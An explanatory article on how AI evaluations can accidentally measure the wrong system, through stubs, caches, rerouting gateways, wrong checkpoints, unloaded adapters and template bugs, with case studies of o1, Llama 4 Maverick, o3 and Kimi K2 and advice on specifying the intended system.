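# Evaluations that accidentally test the wrong AI system, and how to detect it

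## What stands between an evaluator and a model

An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to an AI model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. The public usually sees the result as a number beside the model's name, such as a percentage score on a science exam or the number of harmful answers per hundred requests. Developers use these numbers to decide whether a model is ready for release, governments and outside testers use them to check on the developers, and researchers use them to compare models. All of them assume that the named model produced the answers.

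Most evaluators never have direct access to the model they test. A language model consists of *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the weights of most leading commercial models are on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. The evaluator sends text over a network and gets text back. Several programs, often belonging to different companies, handle that text on the way, and almost any of them can replace the *intended system*, meaning the exact model, settings and surrounding software that the evaluator set out to measure. Some resellers swap models on purpose to save money, but a forgotten setting affects the score in the same way.

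### The path of one question

Suppose an outside tester wants to measure a new model's chemistry knowledge, and one question is which of four compounds is the strongest acid.

A test question starts in the *harness*, the program that sends questions to a model, collects the answers and scores them. The research group EleutherAI built a common one, the LM Evaluation Harness, to test different models with the same inputs and code, as its *Evaluating LLMs* explains. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, maintains another, Inspect, which has three parts: a dataset of questions with target answers, a solver that obtains an answer to each question, and a scorer that grades it.

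An evaluation program can accept as a "model" any code that returns values in the right format, even a random-number generator. The documentation of the LM Evaluation Harness lists three functions that a model must provide, one that returns text and two that return log-probabilities. Models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and at each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *log-probability* is the logarithm of that probability, so a token with probability 0.25 has a log-probability of about −1.39. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the values for its tokens, and on a multiple-choice question the harness can pick the option with the highest total.

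The harness passes the question to a *client library*, code that packages it as a request in the format that a provider's API (its interface for other programs) accepts. The library sends the request to an *endpoint*, which consists of a network address and a model name. These are separate settings, so someone can change the address while the official model name stays in the code and in the results. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched research code for this pattern and traced 17 unofficial resellers to 187 academic papers. The request format can also affect results. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, reports in a newsletter post that the developer MiniMax found a 23-percentage-point gap on one agent test between its own API and the widely used OpenAI-compatible format.

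The request may never leave the evaluator's machine. Many harnesses keep a *cache*, a store of earlier replies that saves time and money. When a request matches an old one, the evaluation software that NVIDIA documents returns the stored reply and skips the call to the model. Tools differ in what they count as a match. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect compares the model name and address, the prompt, the generation settings, the available tools and the repetition number, and keeps replies for a week by default. The agent framework in Agno's *Response Caching* does not compare temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, so a second run at a new temperature can return the answers from the old one.

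If the request does go out, it may pass through a *gateway*, a service that offers many providers' models through one interface. A reseller, or relay, is a gateway that also sells the access. Encryption does not protect the request from the relay, which decrypts it and opens a new connection to whichever model it chooses. The relay can also edit the instructions and fill in the model name that comes back, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They compared 20 relays with the official services and flagged 7 of the 10 cheap ones for answering differently on at least one model, against 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more. The sample was not random, and the difference between the price groups was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). A flag also does not prove that the relay swapped the model, since added instructions or changed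 settings can lower accuracy too. For identical requests, five of the relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did, which could mean hidden extra text or just odd accounting.

The provider's *router* picks the machine, and sometimes the variant of the model, that will handle the request. *Safety classifiers*, programs that screen for dangerous content, may block the acid question or trigger a *fallback*, which automatically hands the request to a different model from the one requested, as happens with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Providers could also route requests to a smaller variant when capacity runs short. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a catalogue of gateway failures by two employees of the vendor Metriqual, includes this possibility but records no case of it for lack of good enough evidence.

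At the far end, a server runs the model from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A developer may have dozens of checkpoints with similar file names. The operator may also have applied *quantization*, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost but changes some answers. For example, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists as possible causes quantization, bugs in the serving software, and errors in the chat template, which is the pattern that turns a conversation into the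 token sequence the model expects.

The response then returns along the same chain to the scorer, which compares it with the answer key and adds a point to the total if they match.

### Four kinds of error

A *stub* is a placeholder that returns fixed or invented answers in place of a model. Engineers use stubs to check that a harness runs before they pay for real answers, but if a stub stays connected, the evaluation tests it instead of the model. This is an easy mistake to make. For example, garak is an open-source program that scans models for vulnerabilities. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the setting that selects a model from OpenAI or Hugging Face can also select a stub that returns blank text or one that echoes the prompt.

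A wrong checkpoint is a real model, often from the right family and under the right name, but a different saved copy from the one the evaluator meant to test. Developers run this risk whenever they test before training ends, as OpenAI did for part of its testing of o1 in 2024. Outside evaluators run it when they use an *alias*, a model name that the provider can point to a different checkpoint over time. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, that most scores shift by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, surrounding software and run. That is plausible for late checkpoints of one model, but there is no reason to expect so small a gap between copies from before and after safety training.

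A *cached output* is a stored earlier answer returned in place of a new one. The intended model may well have written it, but last week or under other settings. The cache can also hide a change of checkpoint. If a provider moves an alias to a new version, the name in the request stays the same, so the cache still returns the old version's answers and the new version gets the old version's score. UK AISI's guidance warns of this and recommends names that include a version date. If a stub once ran at the real model's address under the same name, the cache may also keep returning the stub's answers after someone has fixed the connection.

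A misconfigured or rerouted endpoint is the broadest category: it includes a wrong address, a gateway that forwards requests to a cheaper model, a fallback, and the right weights with the wrong settings. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect such swaps, the substitute is typically an older release, a smaller sibling or a model from another family, and it may answer only some of the requests. Researchers who audit endpoints take precautions with their own reference copies. For example, the experiments in *KBF* (2026) fix the provider at the gateway and turn off fallback routing. Wrong settings alone can greatly change results. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS through the gateway OpenRouter, one provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. In September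 2026 OpenAI raised the published score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level customers could not buy.

In all four cases, something other than the intended system produces the answers. A different fault occurs when the intended model answers but the test environment is wrong. This happened in the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

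### Why the score looks normal

A harness usually stops or logs an error when it gets no reply, but it carries on and reports a score when it gets the wrong one. Pandey and Singh distinguish "loud" failures, which trigger alarms, from "silent" ones, which return the web's standard success code and pass every routine health check. They had a silent failure in their own testing. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, one overwrote the other's record, so some turns of the conversation never reached the model. They found the bug only because a measure of consistency across long conversations dropped without explanation.

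Stubs can produce respectable scores. The scanner described in 0DIN's *Mock LLM* includes a stub that can imitate a safe model, a vulnerable one or a mixture, giving attack success rates (the share of hostile prompts that get an unsafe answer) of roughly 0%, 100% and 50% respectively. The mixture is the default, and the documentation recommends it for a "realistic-looking" report. In garak's *Basic test*, the blank stub scores 10 out of 10, although the grader there is also a dummy that passes everything. A placeholder in the scorer can also mislead. The small developer Kalei AI retracted part of a leaderboard after finding that every model tested on "conflict" games had scored exactly 0.15 because the scoring function for those games did not exist and the program returned a default value. The right models had been tested, but the identical scores had at first looked like a weakness they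 shared.

A real substitute model is harder to spot, because benchmarks are noisy and a decent substitute's score falls within the noise. Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with different prompts and temperatures. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. At one reseller, Zhang and colleagues found that answers sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from a different company. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.93% on GPQA-Diamond, against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini, and a change of prompt can shift a score by more than that. The two models differed clearly only on a harder test, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where the scores were 3.33% and 14.44%.

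The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI results in which GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond at some providers and below 40% at others. Some of that gap came from failed requests, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this comparison. Someone who had used only one low-scoring provider would have had a single score for a new model and, quite possibly, no other score to show that something was wrong. The International Network suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores, but those may not exist for an unreleased model or a private test.

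### Which way the error points

A ten-point error in a ranking is embarrassing, but in a safety test it can reverse a decision. When the model tested by mistake is weaker than the intended one, the wrong decision is usually to treat a dangerous model as safe.

Take an invented case. A developer has decided that any model scoring 60% or more on a 200-question test of hazardous knowledge must get extra safeguards before release. The intended model would answer 140 questions correctly, or 70%. A smaller model in the same family would answer 70, or 35%. If a gateway sends a fraction ρ of the questions to the smaller model at random, the expected score is

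(1 − ρ) × 70% + ρ × 35%

With half the questions misdirected, the score is 52.5%, and the model is released without the safeguards. The break-even share of misdirected questions is ρ = 10/35, about 29%, so on average three in ten are enough to cause this.

Safety classifiers make this worse because they do not flag questions at random. Suppose they flag 60 of the 200 questions, of which the intended model would have answered 42 correctly, and the fallback model refuses all 60. The score falls to 98 out of 200, or 49%, although the intended model got 70% of the questions that reached it. Whether 49% is a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. It may describe the product customers use fairly accurately, but it badly understates what the model can do if someone steals the weights or bypasses the classifiers.

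Testing a stand-in's behaviour can make the intended model look safer or more harmful than it is. If the intended model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 bad requests, a stand-in with stricter safeguards might do so for 5, and one with no safeguards for 60. A laxer stand-in can also lead a researcher to believe an attack works when it fails on the official model.

Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests to three resellers and to the official services, then graded the answers on a scale where higher means more harmful. For GPT-5-mini, one reseller scored 0.04 under one type of attack, double the official service's 0.02, but both scores are close to zero. The difference was more serious for Gemini-2.5-flash. Under another attack, the official model scored 0.90 and all three resellers scored about 0.67, so a safety tester using any of them would have understated the harm by about a quarter.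 Stronger safeguards are probably not the whole explanation, since the same resellers scored about 37% on a medical exam where the official model scored 83.82%. The resellers may not have been serving a different model either, since Gemini-2.5-flash was the closest match for all three in the fingerprint test.

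## Deciding which system the evaluation should test

An evaluator has to decide which system to test before anyone can say that the evaluation reached the wrong one. The model's name is not specific enough, because "o1" can refer to several checkpoints, each of which can run with or without safety classifiers, web search or extra thinking time. Two evaluators can both truthfully report that they tested o1 even though the systems they tested behave quite differently. The evaluator therefore has to choose a *snapshot*, which is a checkpoint that the developer has frozen under a fixed name, and decide how many of the safeguards and how much of the product software to include.

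### With or without safeguards

Developers train some safeguards into a model's weights during *post-training*, the later stage of training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers, which an operator can switch off without changing the weights. Either kind can be present or absent, so an evaluator has at least four systems to choose from.

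| System | What it includes | What a test of it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bare weights | The released weights, with no classifiers or product software | What someone who obtains the weights has before changing them |
| Reduced-refusal version | Weights trained to help with almost any request | What the model could do for someone who gets past its refusals |
| Safeguarded model | The released weights plus classifiers | How often the safeguards stop dangerous requests, and how often they block harmless ones |
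| Product | The safeguarded model plus the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), search, tools and routing | What users actually get |

The reduced-refusal version is a separate set of weights from the released model. OpenAI (2025) calls such versions "pre-mitigation" in the system card for o3-mini. (A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model.) Their post-training differs from the released model's and teaches them to help even when the answer would be unsafe. They may differ from the release in other ways too, such as how well they use tools. A pre-mitigation model's score is an estimate of what the released model could do without its refusals.

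When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, so a worst-case test has to include retraining. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, for biological and chemical tasks and for hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model still fell short of the company's "High" capability level. That conclusion covers attackers whose training methods are no better than OpenAI's were at the time. A test of the chat product could not have supported it, because an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to use the product.

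A result for one system can't be assumed to hold for another, because ability and willingness vary separately. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured both in four commercial models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They had no access to reduced-refusal versions, so they estimated ability with chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger safety filters. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. If someone stole the weights of o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro and removed the refusals, o1 would probably be more dangerous, but this can't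 be inferred from the compliance rates alone.

Compliance rates for single requests can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. Suppose a model complies with 15% of dangerous requests, and each rewording of a request is an independent try. Someone who tries ten wordings then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real rewordings are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but an evaluator who wants to know how safeguards hold up against persistent attackers has to test repeated attempts at the same request.

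As of July 2025, published results were not comparable across companies. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. The researchers rated OpenAI's reporting on o1 the most transparent because it covered the model both before and after safety measures, though the o1 system card had already drawn heavy criticism for a different reason.

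### The system card for o1

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024, along with a system card. The industry analyst Dylan Patel soon pointed out that o1 did worse on many of OpenAI's own benchmarks than o1-preview, which had been public since September. Patel suspected that OpenAI had quantized the model too heavily or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said instead that some of the benchmarks had not been run on the release version. The preparedness evaluations, OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks, had been run on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well.

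The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and called the practice unacceptable. OpenAI had published the results under the name o1 on the day it released a more capable o1, in a document meant to show that the new model was safe to release. Before learning about the earlier checkpoint, Zvi had written a full draft that rejected the results on autonomous work as unbelievable for a model that performed so well in use. Zvi also could not tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a stronger version released at about the same time. Zvi sent OpenAI a list of questions on December 11 and had no substantive reply two days later.

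Some of this went too far. Zvi treated nearly every number in the card as obsolete, although roon had mentioned only the preparedness evaluations and "some" benchmarks. Zvi also assumed that METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own, had used the final o1, but METR had received an earlier checkpoint too. Still, if someone who reads system cards closely could not tell which results came from which version, most other readers had little chance of doing so.

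OpenAI held that the changes after the tested checkpoint were incremental, so the earlier results still applied. Roon added that the company had to write these cards more often because progress was so fast. Roon also said the preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

A rough measurement is good enough when a model is well below the risk level that would block its release. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium or below after safety measures. It had rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. If testing the old checkpoint had understated o1's cybersecurity risk by one level, the correct rating would have been Medium, and OpenAI could still have released it. Zvi thought an error of that size was quite possible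 but a true rating of High was unlikely. The margin was smaller for biological weapons, where a rating one level higher would have blocked the release.

A small change in training can cause a large change in results. In agent tests, where a model works through a task with software tools, a small fault can fail the whole task. A model that knows how to break into a server but formats its commands wrongly scores zero. METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. If a little more post-training fixes the faults behind half of those 42, and the model then solves those tasks, its score rises to 61 with no change in its underlying knowledge.

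The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had the same problem when they tested a version of o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They found faults in its tool use and output formatting, so they adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. On 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the easier tasks in a British set, it solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. The remaining faults may explain the lower score, but it could also be chance, since the whole set has only 47 tasks. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of their tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

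So better instruction-following, the change that roon described, can affect these scores a lot, and it would tend to make the released model look more capable than the tested one. That weakens a safety argument based on the old results, because they would understate what the released model can do. OpenAI itself describes its preparedness results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and testing a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further. OpenAI may still have been right that o1 was safe to release. To support the claim that the old results applied, it could have run a bridging test, which gives a sample of the same tasks to both checkpoints.

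### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

In two cases the following year, the tested version scored higher than the one the public got.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on April 5, 2025. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praises Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and, in the same sentence, reports an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. The version people could download was different from the experimental one. Interconnects' *Llama 4* recounts that testers noticed because the model on LMArena behaved very differently from Maverick elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

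LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In them, the model wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena changed its policies and wrote, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customized to win human votes. AI News reported that LMArena also tested the public version, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

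In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta also used the word "experimental" in both the post and the model's name. LMArena tested the system that Meta submitted, so its measurement was sound. Readers mistakenly applied the score to the model they could download, and the wording of Meta's sentence encouraged that mistake.

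OpenAI used the name o3 for both a reasoning model tested before release and the one it later released. On December 20, 2024, François Chollet of ARC Prize announced that "OpenAI's new o3 system" had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A configuration with 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%. The announcement, which Willison (2024) quoted, disclosed the computing power and that OpenAI had trained the system on the public part of the test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it and got 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

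ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the December system "o3-preview" and lists five differences that OpenAI had confirmed: the released o3 was a different model, it could take images as input, it had less computing power per question, OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed to the gap in scores. Missing answers explain only a little of it. At the medium setting, o3 returned 93 of 100 answers and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%. The high setting would have made a fairer comparison with December, but o3 returned only 37 answers. It got 82% of them right, but ARC Prize refused to treat that as a score because o3 tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

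Differences in testing could explain some or all of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's o3 scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI scored the released o3 at around 10%, well below the highest figure OpenAI had given in December. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had used a newer edition of the problems, and it suggested that OpenAI might have used better surrounding software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed that the model itself had changed.

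### Accident, poor labelling and selective presentation

With o1, Maverick and o3, somebody at the developer knew which version was running, but readers thought the result described a different one. These cases differ from accidents, such as a stub left connected or a gateway that sends questions to the wrong model, where the system that answers isn't the one the evaluator meant to test.

Poor labelling best describes the o1 case. The results were real and OpenAI had a use for them, but it published them under a name that also belonged to another system. The Maverick case is closer to selective presentation, because Meta picked the version that did best with voters and put its score next to the name of a product that did worse. The o3 announcement falls in between. OpenAI disclosed the most important conditions but promoted a level of performance that it never sold under that name. The raised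 cybersecurity score of GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case.

Records made at the time of testing are better evidence of motive than the direction of the error. If a tester wrote down the intended version beforehand and the logs show another, the error was probably an accident. If the developer tested several versions and published only the best, that was selection, regardless of the footnote's wording. The direction of the error does help explain the Maverick case, because marketing inflates scores while carelessness can push them either way. But it is a poor guide for dangerous-capability tests, where a low score is convenient because it clears the model for release. The low o1 scores were bad advertising for OpenAI but helped the model's safety case, so they are weak evidence about intent.

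### How developers and testers name what they tested

OpenAI labelled its next card, for o3-mini in January 2025, better. The card lists two checkpoints, "o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint" and the launched one, and shows which results came from each.

| Result in the o3-mini card | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), invented facts and bias | Launched checkpoint |
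| Comparisons by outside red-teamers, people hired to provoke harmful answers | Near-final checkpoint |
| Public jailbreaking contest | Near-final checkpoint |
| Two persuasion tests with human participants | Near-final checkpoint |
| Other preparedness tests | Launched checkpoint, plus pre-mitigation versions |
| Comparison scores for live models such as GPT-4o | Latest version at the time |

OpenAI again argued that the later changes were small and that the base model was the same, but this time far fewer results depended on that argument. Those results all come from tests with people, which are slow and expensive to repeat. In the jailbreaking contest, 3.6% of attacks on the near-final checkpoint succeeded, compared with 1.9% for o1. The card has no matching figure for the launched version, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's claim that the result carries over.

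The labels were still imprecise. The text introduces the results on invented facts as a comparison with GPT-4o, while the table heading is "GPT 4o-mini", a smaller and weaker model. This is probably a typing error, but readers cannot tell which model scored 52.4% in that column. A score from the "latest version" of GPT-4o is also hard to reproduce once OpenAI updates the model.

Outside testers depend on what the developer tells them. US AISI and UK AISI gave exact dated names for their comparison models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but not for o1, the subject of the report. They described o1 in one place as an early, pre-deployment version and in another as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, and a dated identifier would have made clear which version they tested.

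Testing before release was still normal in 2026, because a warning is most useful before the public has the model. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the form of "a pre-release snapshot", as hugobowne describes it in *METR*. The snapshot rediscovered four of five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The label "pre-release snapshot" is a reason not to assume that the public model would score the same. To find out whether it would, a tester also needs the snapshot's identifier and a list of what changed before launch.

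### Writing the specification

An evaluator can avoid most disputes about which system was intended by writing down a description of it before the first run. An evaluator who has already seen the scores may be tempted to decide that the best-scoring version was the intended one. Each detail of the description should be specific enough that a second person could check it and find it false. "Latest version" and "standard safeguards" are too vague, since two people could check them and reach different answers.

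Take the invented developer from earlier, with its 60% line on a test of hazardous knowledge. The decision turns on what the model knows, so the developer should test a reduced-refusal version. Its specification might look like this, for a model called Corvid 3:

| Item | Intended system | How a second person checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether Corvid 3 needs extra safeguards; the line is 60% on 200 questions | Compare with the written release policy |
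| Weights | Snapshot corvid-3-helpful-2026-11-20, at 16-bit precision | Compare the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the developer's record |
| Relation to release | Same base model as release candidate 2, with different post-training to reduce refusals | Read the training record for both versions |
| Safeguards | No classifiers and no fallback model | Inspect the server's configuration |
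| Instructions | System prompt version 3 and the chat template supplied with the snapshot | Read the full text sent for one question |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, temperature 1, at most 32,000 tokens per answer, one attempt | Read the settings that the server received |
| Tools | None, and no internet access | Inspect the tool list and try to open an outside connection |
| Route | The developer's own test server, with no gateway and no cache | Trace one request from harness to server |
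| Scope of the result | What this snapshot knows under these settings; a later release candidate needs a new run or a bridging test | Compare the snapshot name in the published result with this sheet |

An outside tester may be unable to fill in every line. For example, a developer might not disclose the precision of the weights or whether a classifier was running. The tester should then write "unknown" and name the person they asked. If the developer later says that the public model differs from the tested one, readers can at least see which lines might have changed.

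## Serving and calling the intended model

Once the specification exists, the evaluator either loads the weights and sets up the software around them, or sends requests to a company that has done so. Evaluators who run the model themselves can inspect every file, but they have to put the parts together correctly. Paying for access avoids that work, but the evaluator can't see how the provider did it.

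### Loading the weights

An open model comes as a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's shape, a tokenizer that turns text into tokens, and the chat template. The evaluator gives the path of a local folder or the name of an online repository to a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang. The program builds the network from the configuration, loads the weights into it and starts accepting requests.

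The serving program checks that the weights fit the network, but every checkpoint from the same training run passes that check. Suppose the developer of a fictional model, Corvid 3, keeps checkpoints in folders called step-19000 and step-190000. An operator who drops a zero loads a model with a tenth of the training, and the server presents it under whatever name the operator typed in. Comparing the loaded files' hash with the one in the specification reveals the mistake in seconds.

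Online repositories also change, and requesting a model by name alone usually fetches the newest revision. Moonshot AI corrected Kimi K2's chat template after release, so people who downloaded the model by name before the correction got a different template from those who downloaded it later. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of small safety classifiers, avoids this ambiguity by listing a commit, the identifier of one exact revision, for every model it uses. A fixed revision can preserve an old bug, so it helps to check what the developer has changed since.

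If a checkpoint lacks a layer that the network needs, Hugging Face's Transformers, the most common library for open models, fills the layer with random numbers and prints a warning. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* describes classifiers whose final layer nobody saved, so every load creates a new random layer and gives completely different results. The same warning also appears when the missing layer will be loaded from a second file, so people learn to ignore it.

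### Adapters that leave the base model unchanged

Many fine-tuned models consist of a *base model* and a small separate file, an *adapter*, that modifies it. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W, the adapter stores two thin matrices, A and B, and the modified weights are

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a fixed scaling number. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 needs only 131,072 for the same matrix, less than 1% as many.

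In standard LoRA, the adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. If the trained values fail to load, the model answers exactly as the base model would. This is especially dangerous in a worst-case safety test, where the adapter contains the weight changes from the attacker's retraining. The evaluator would see the released model's refusals and conclude that the model resists retraining.

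One common error, according to Hugging Face, is loading a trained adapter with the function that creates a new one. Transformers also used to give no warning when values were missing from an adapter file, only when the file contained unexpected ones, according to Hugging Face's *[PEFT] Add warning for missing key in LoRA adapter*. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* describes pilot runs in which the names of the layers to adapt did not match the names in the model. The adapter library stops only if every name is wrong, so if some are right, it adapts only those layers.

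A correctly loaded adapter has no effect if the request doesn't specify it. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a server can offer both the base model and its adapters, and the model name in each request determines which one is used. An evaluator who leaves the base model's name in the harness therefore tests the base model. Some multimodal models have default adapters for particular types of input, such as audio. If a prompt contains more than one of these types, vLLM applies none of the default adapters.

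Other adapters load but change the model in the wrong way. With one optional vLLM setting, the operator must declare how an adapter file arranges its weights, and vLLM doesn't check the declaration. If it is wrong, the adapter loads without an error but the model gives garbage answers. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training models after pretraining, warns that matching layer names do not prove that an adapter works. The training code, the export code and the serving program must all handle the adapter correctly.

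Public adapters are often mislabelled or defective. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether each of 80 randomly sampled adapters declared exactly the model in use as its base and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 6 passed both checks. Of the sampled adapters that loaded, 66% had a base-model mismatch.

To measure the change, they squared every entry of sBA, added up the squares across all layers and took the square root. One "code" adapter for Llama 3.1 scored 0.02, too little to alter the answers beyond rounding error. They set a minimum of 1.0, and the four adapters they accepted scored between 1.07 and 16.62. They report that any minimum from 0.1 to 1.5 would give the same decisions, but 1.5 would have excluded their own adapter at 1.07. The score can screen out empty files, but it is a poor measure of how much an adapter affects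 behaviour.

The base-model check found the more damaging fault, an adapter offered for Llama 3.1 that had been trained on Llama 3. It changed the answers visibly but not meaningfully. Aharon and colleagues were studying how much merging several adapters into a model makes it forget. With the two defective adapters included, merging seemed to lower the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 21.7 percentage points. Without them the drop was 9.2 points. Nearly all the difference came from the Llama 3 adapter, so most of the apparent loss was due to a labelling error rather than the merging method.

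The most direct test is to send about ten prompts to the server with and without the adapter and compare the log-probabilities. If they are identical, the adapter isn't working. If they differ, asking a few questions that the fine-tuning should have affected will show whether the change is in the right direction.

### A worked case: Kimi K2's tool calls

A model with the correct weights can still fail if the software around it formats its input wrongly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the behaviour of Moonshot AI's own Kimi K2 service on a vLLM server. The test used 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to make a *tool call*, a structured request to run a program such as a web search. Moonshot AI's service produced 1,286 calls, all valid. The vLLM server produced 218 valid calls and 30 invalid ones, although almost every request completed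 normally.

The engineer built the full prompt with Kimi's own template code, then sent it to a simpler vLLM interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the model could make the calls and that vLLM had probably been preparing the prompt wrongly.

The main fault was that the prompt did not end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds this marker only when the calling program sets a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that the template function explicitly lists. Kimi's function did not list this one but accepted it through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.

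Another problem occurred in longer conversations when an earlier message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and Kimi's template printed the list's program code into the prompt. The remaining fault was in the parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's answer. It expected identifiers such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", particularly when that format had appeared earlier in the conversation. The parser then hit an error and discarded an otherwise usable call.

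After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives 1,007 in a table and 971 in the text). More than 300 calls were still invalid, partly because the model asked for tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot AI's service prevents this by restricting the model to the listed tools, and it also rewrites old identifiers into the expected format. An evaluator who wants to test "Kimi K2" must decide whether these two features are part of the intended system. Without them, the evaluation tests the model's weights with less supporting software than Moonshot AI's customers get.

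### Precision and bugs in the serving software

A model can run at a different numerical precision than the operator asked for. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* guards against a graphics-card feature that does matrix multiplication at reduced precision even when the program specifies 32-bit numbers. The study's software reads the setting back from the running program and stores it with the results, which is safer than trusting the configuration file. The highest precision isn't always the right one. OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in a 4-bit format, so running those weights at 4 bits tests the model as released.

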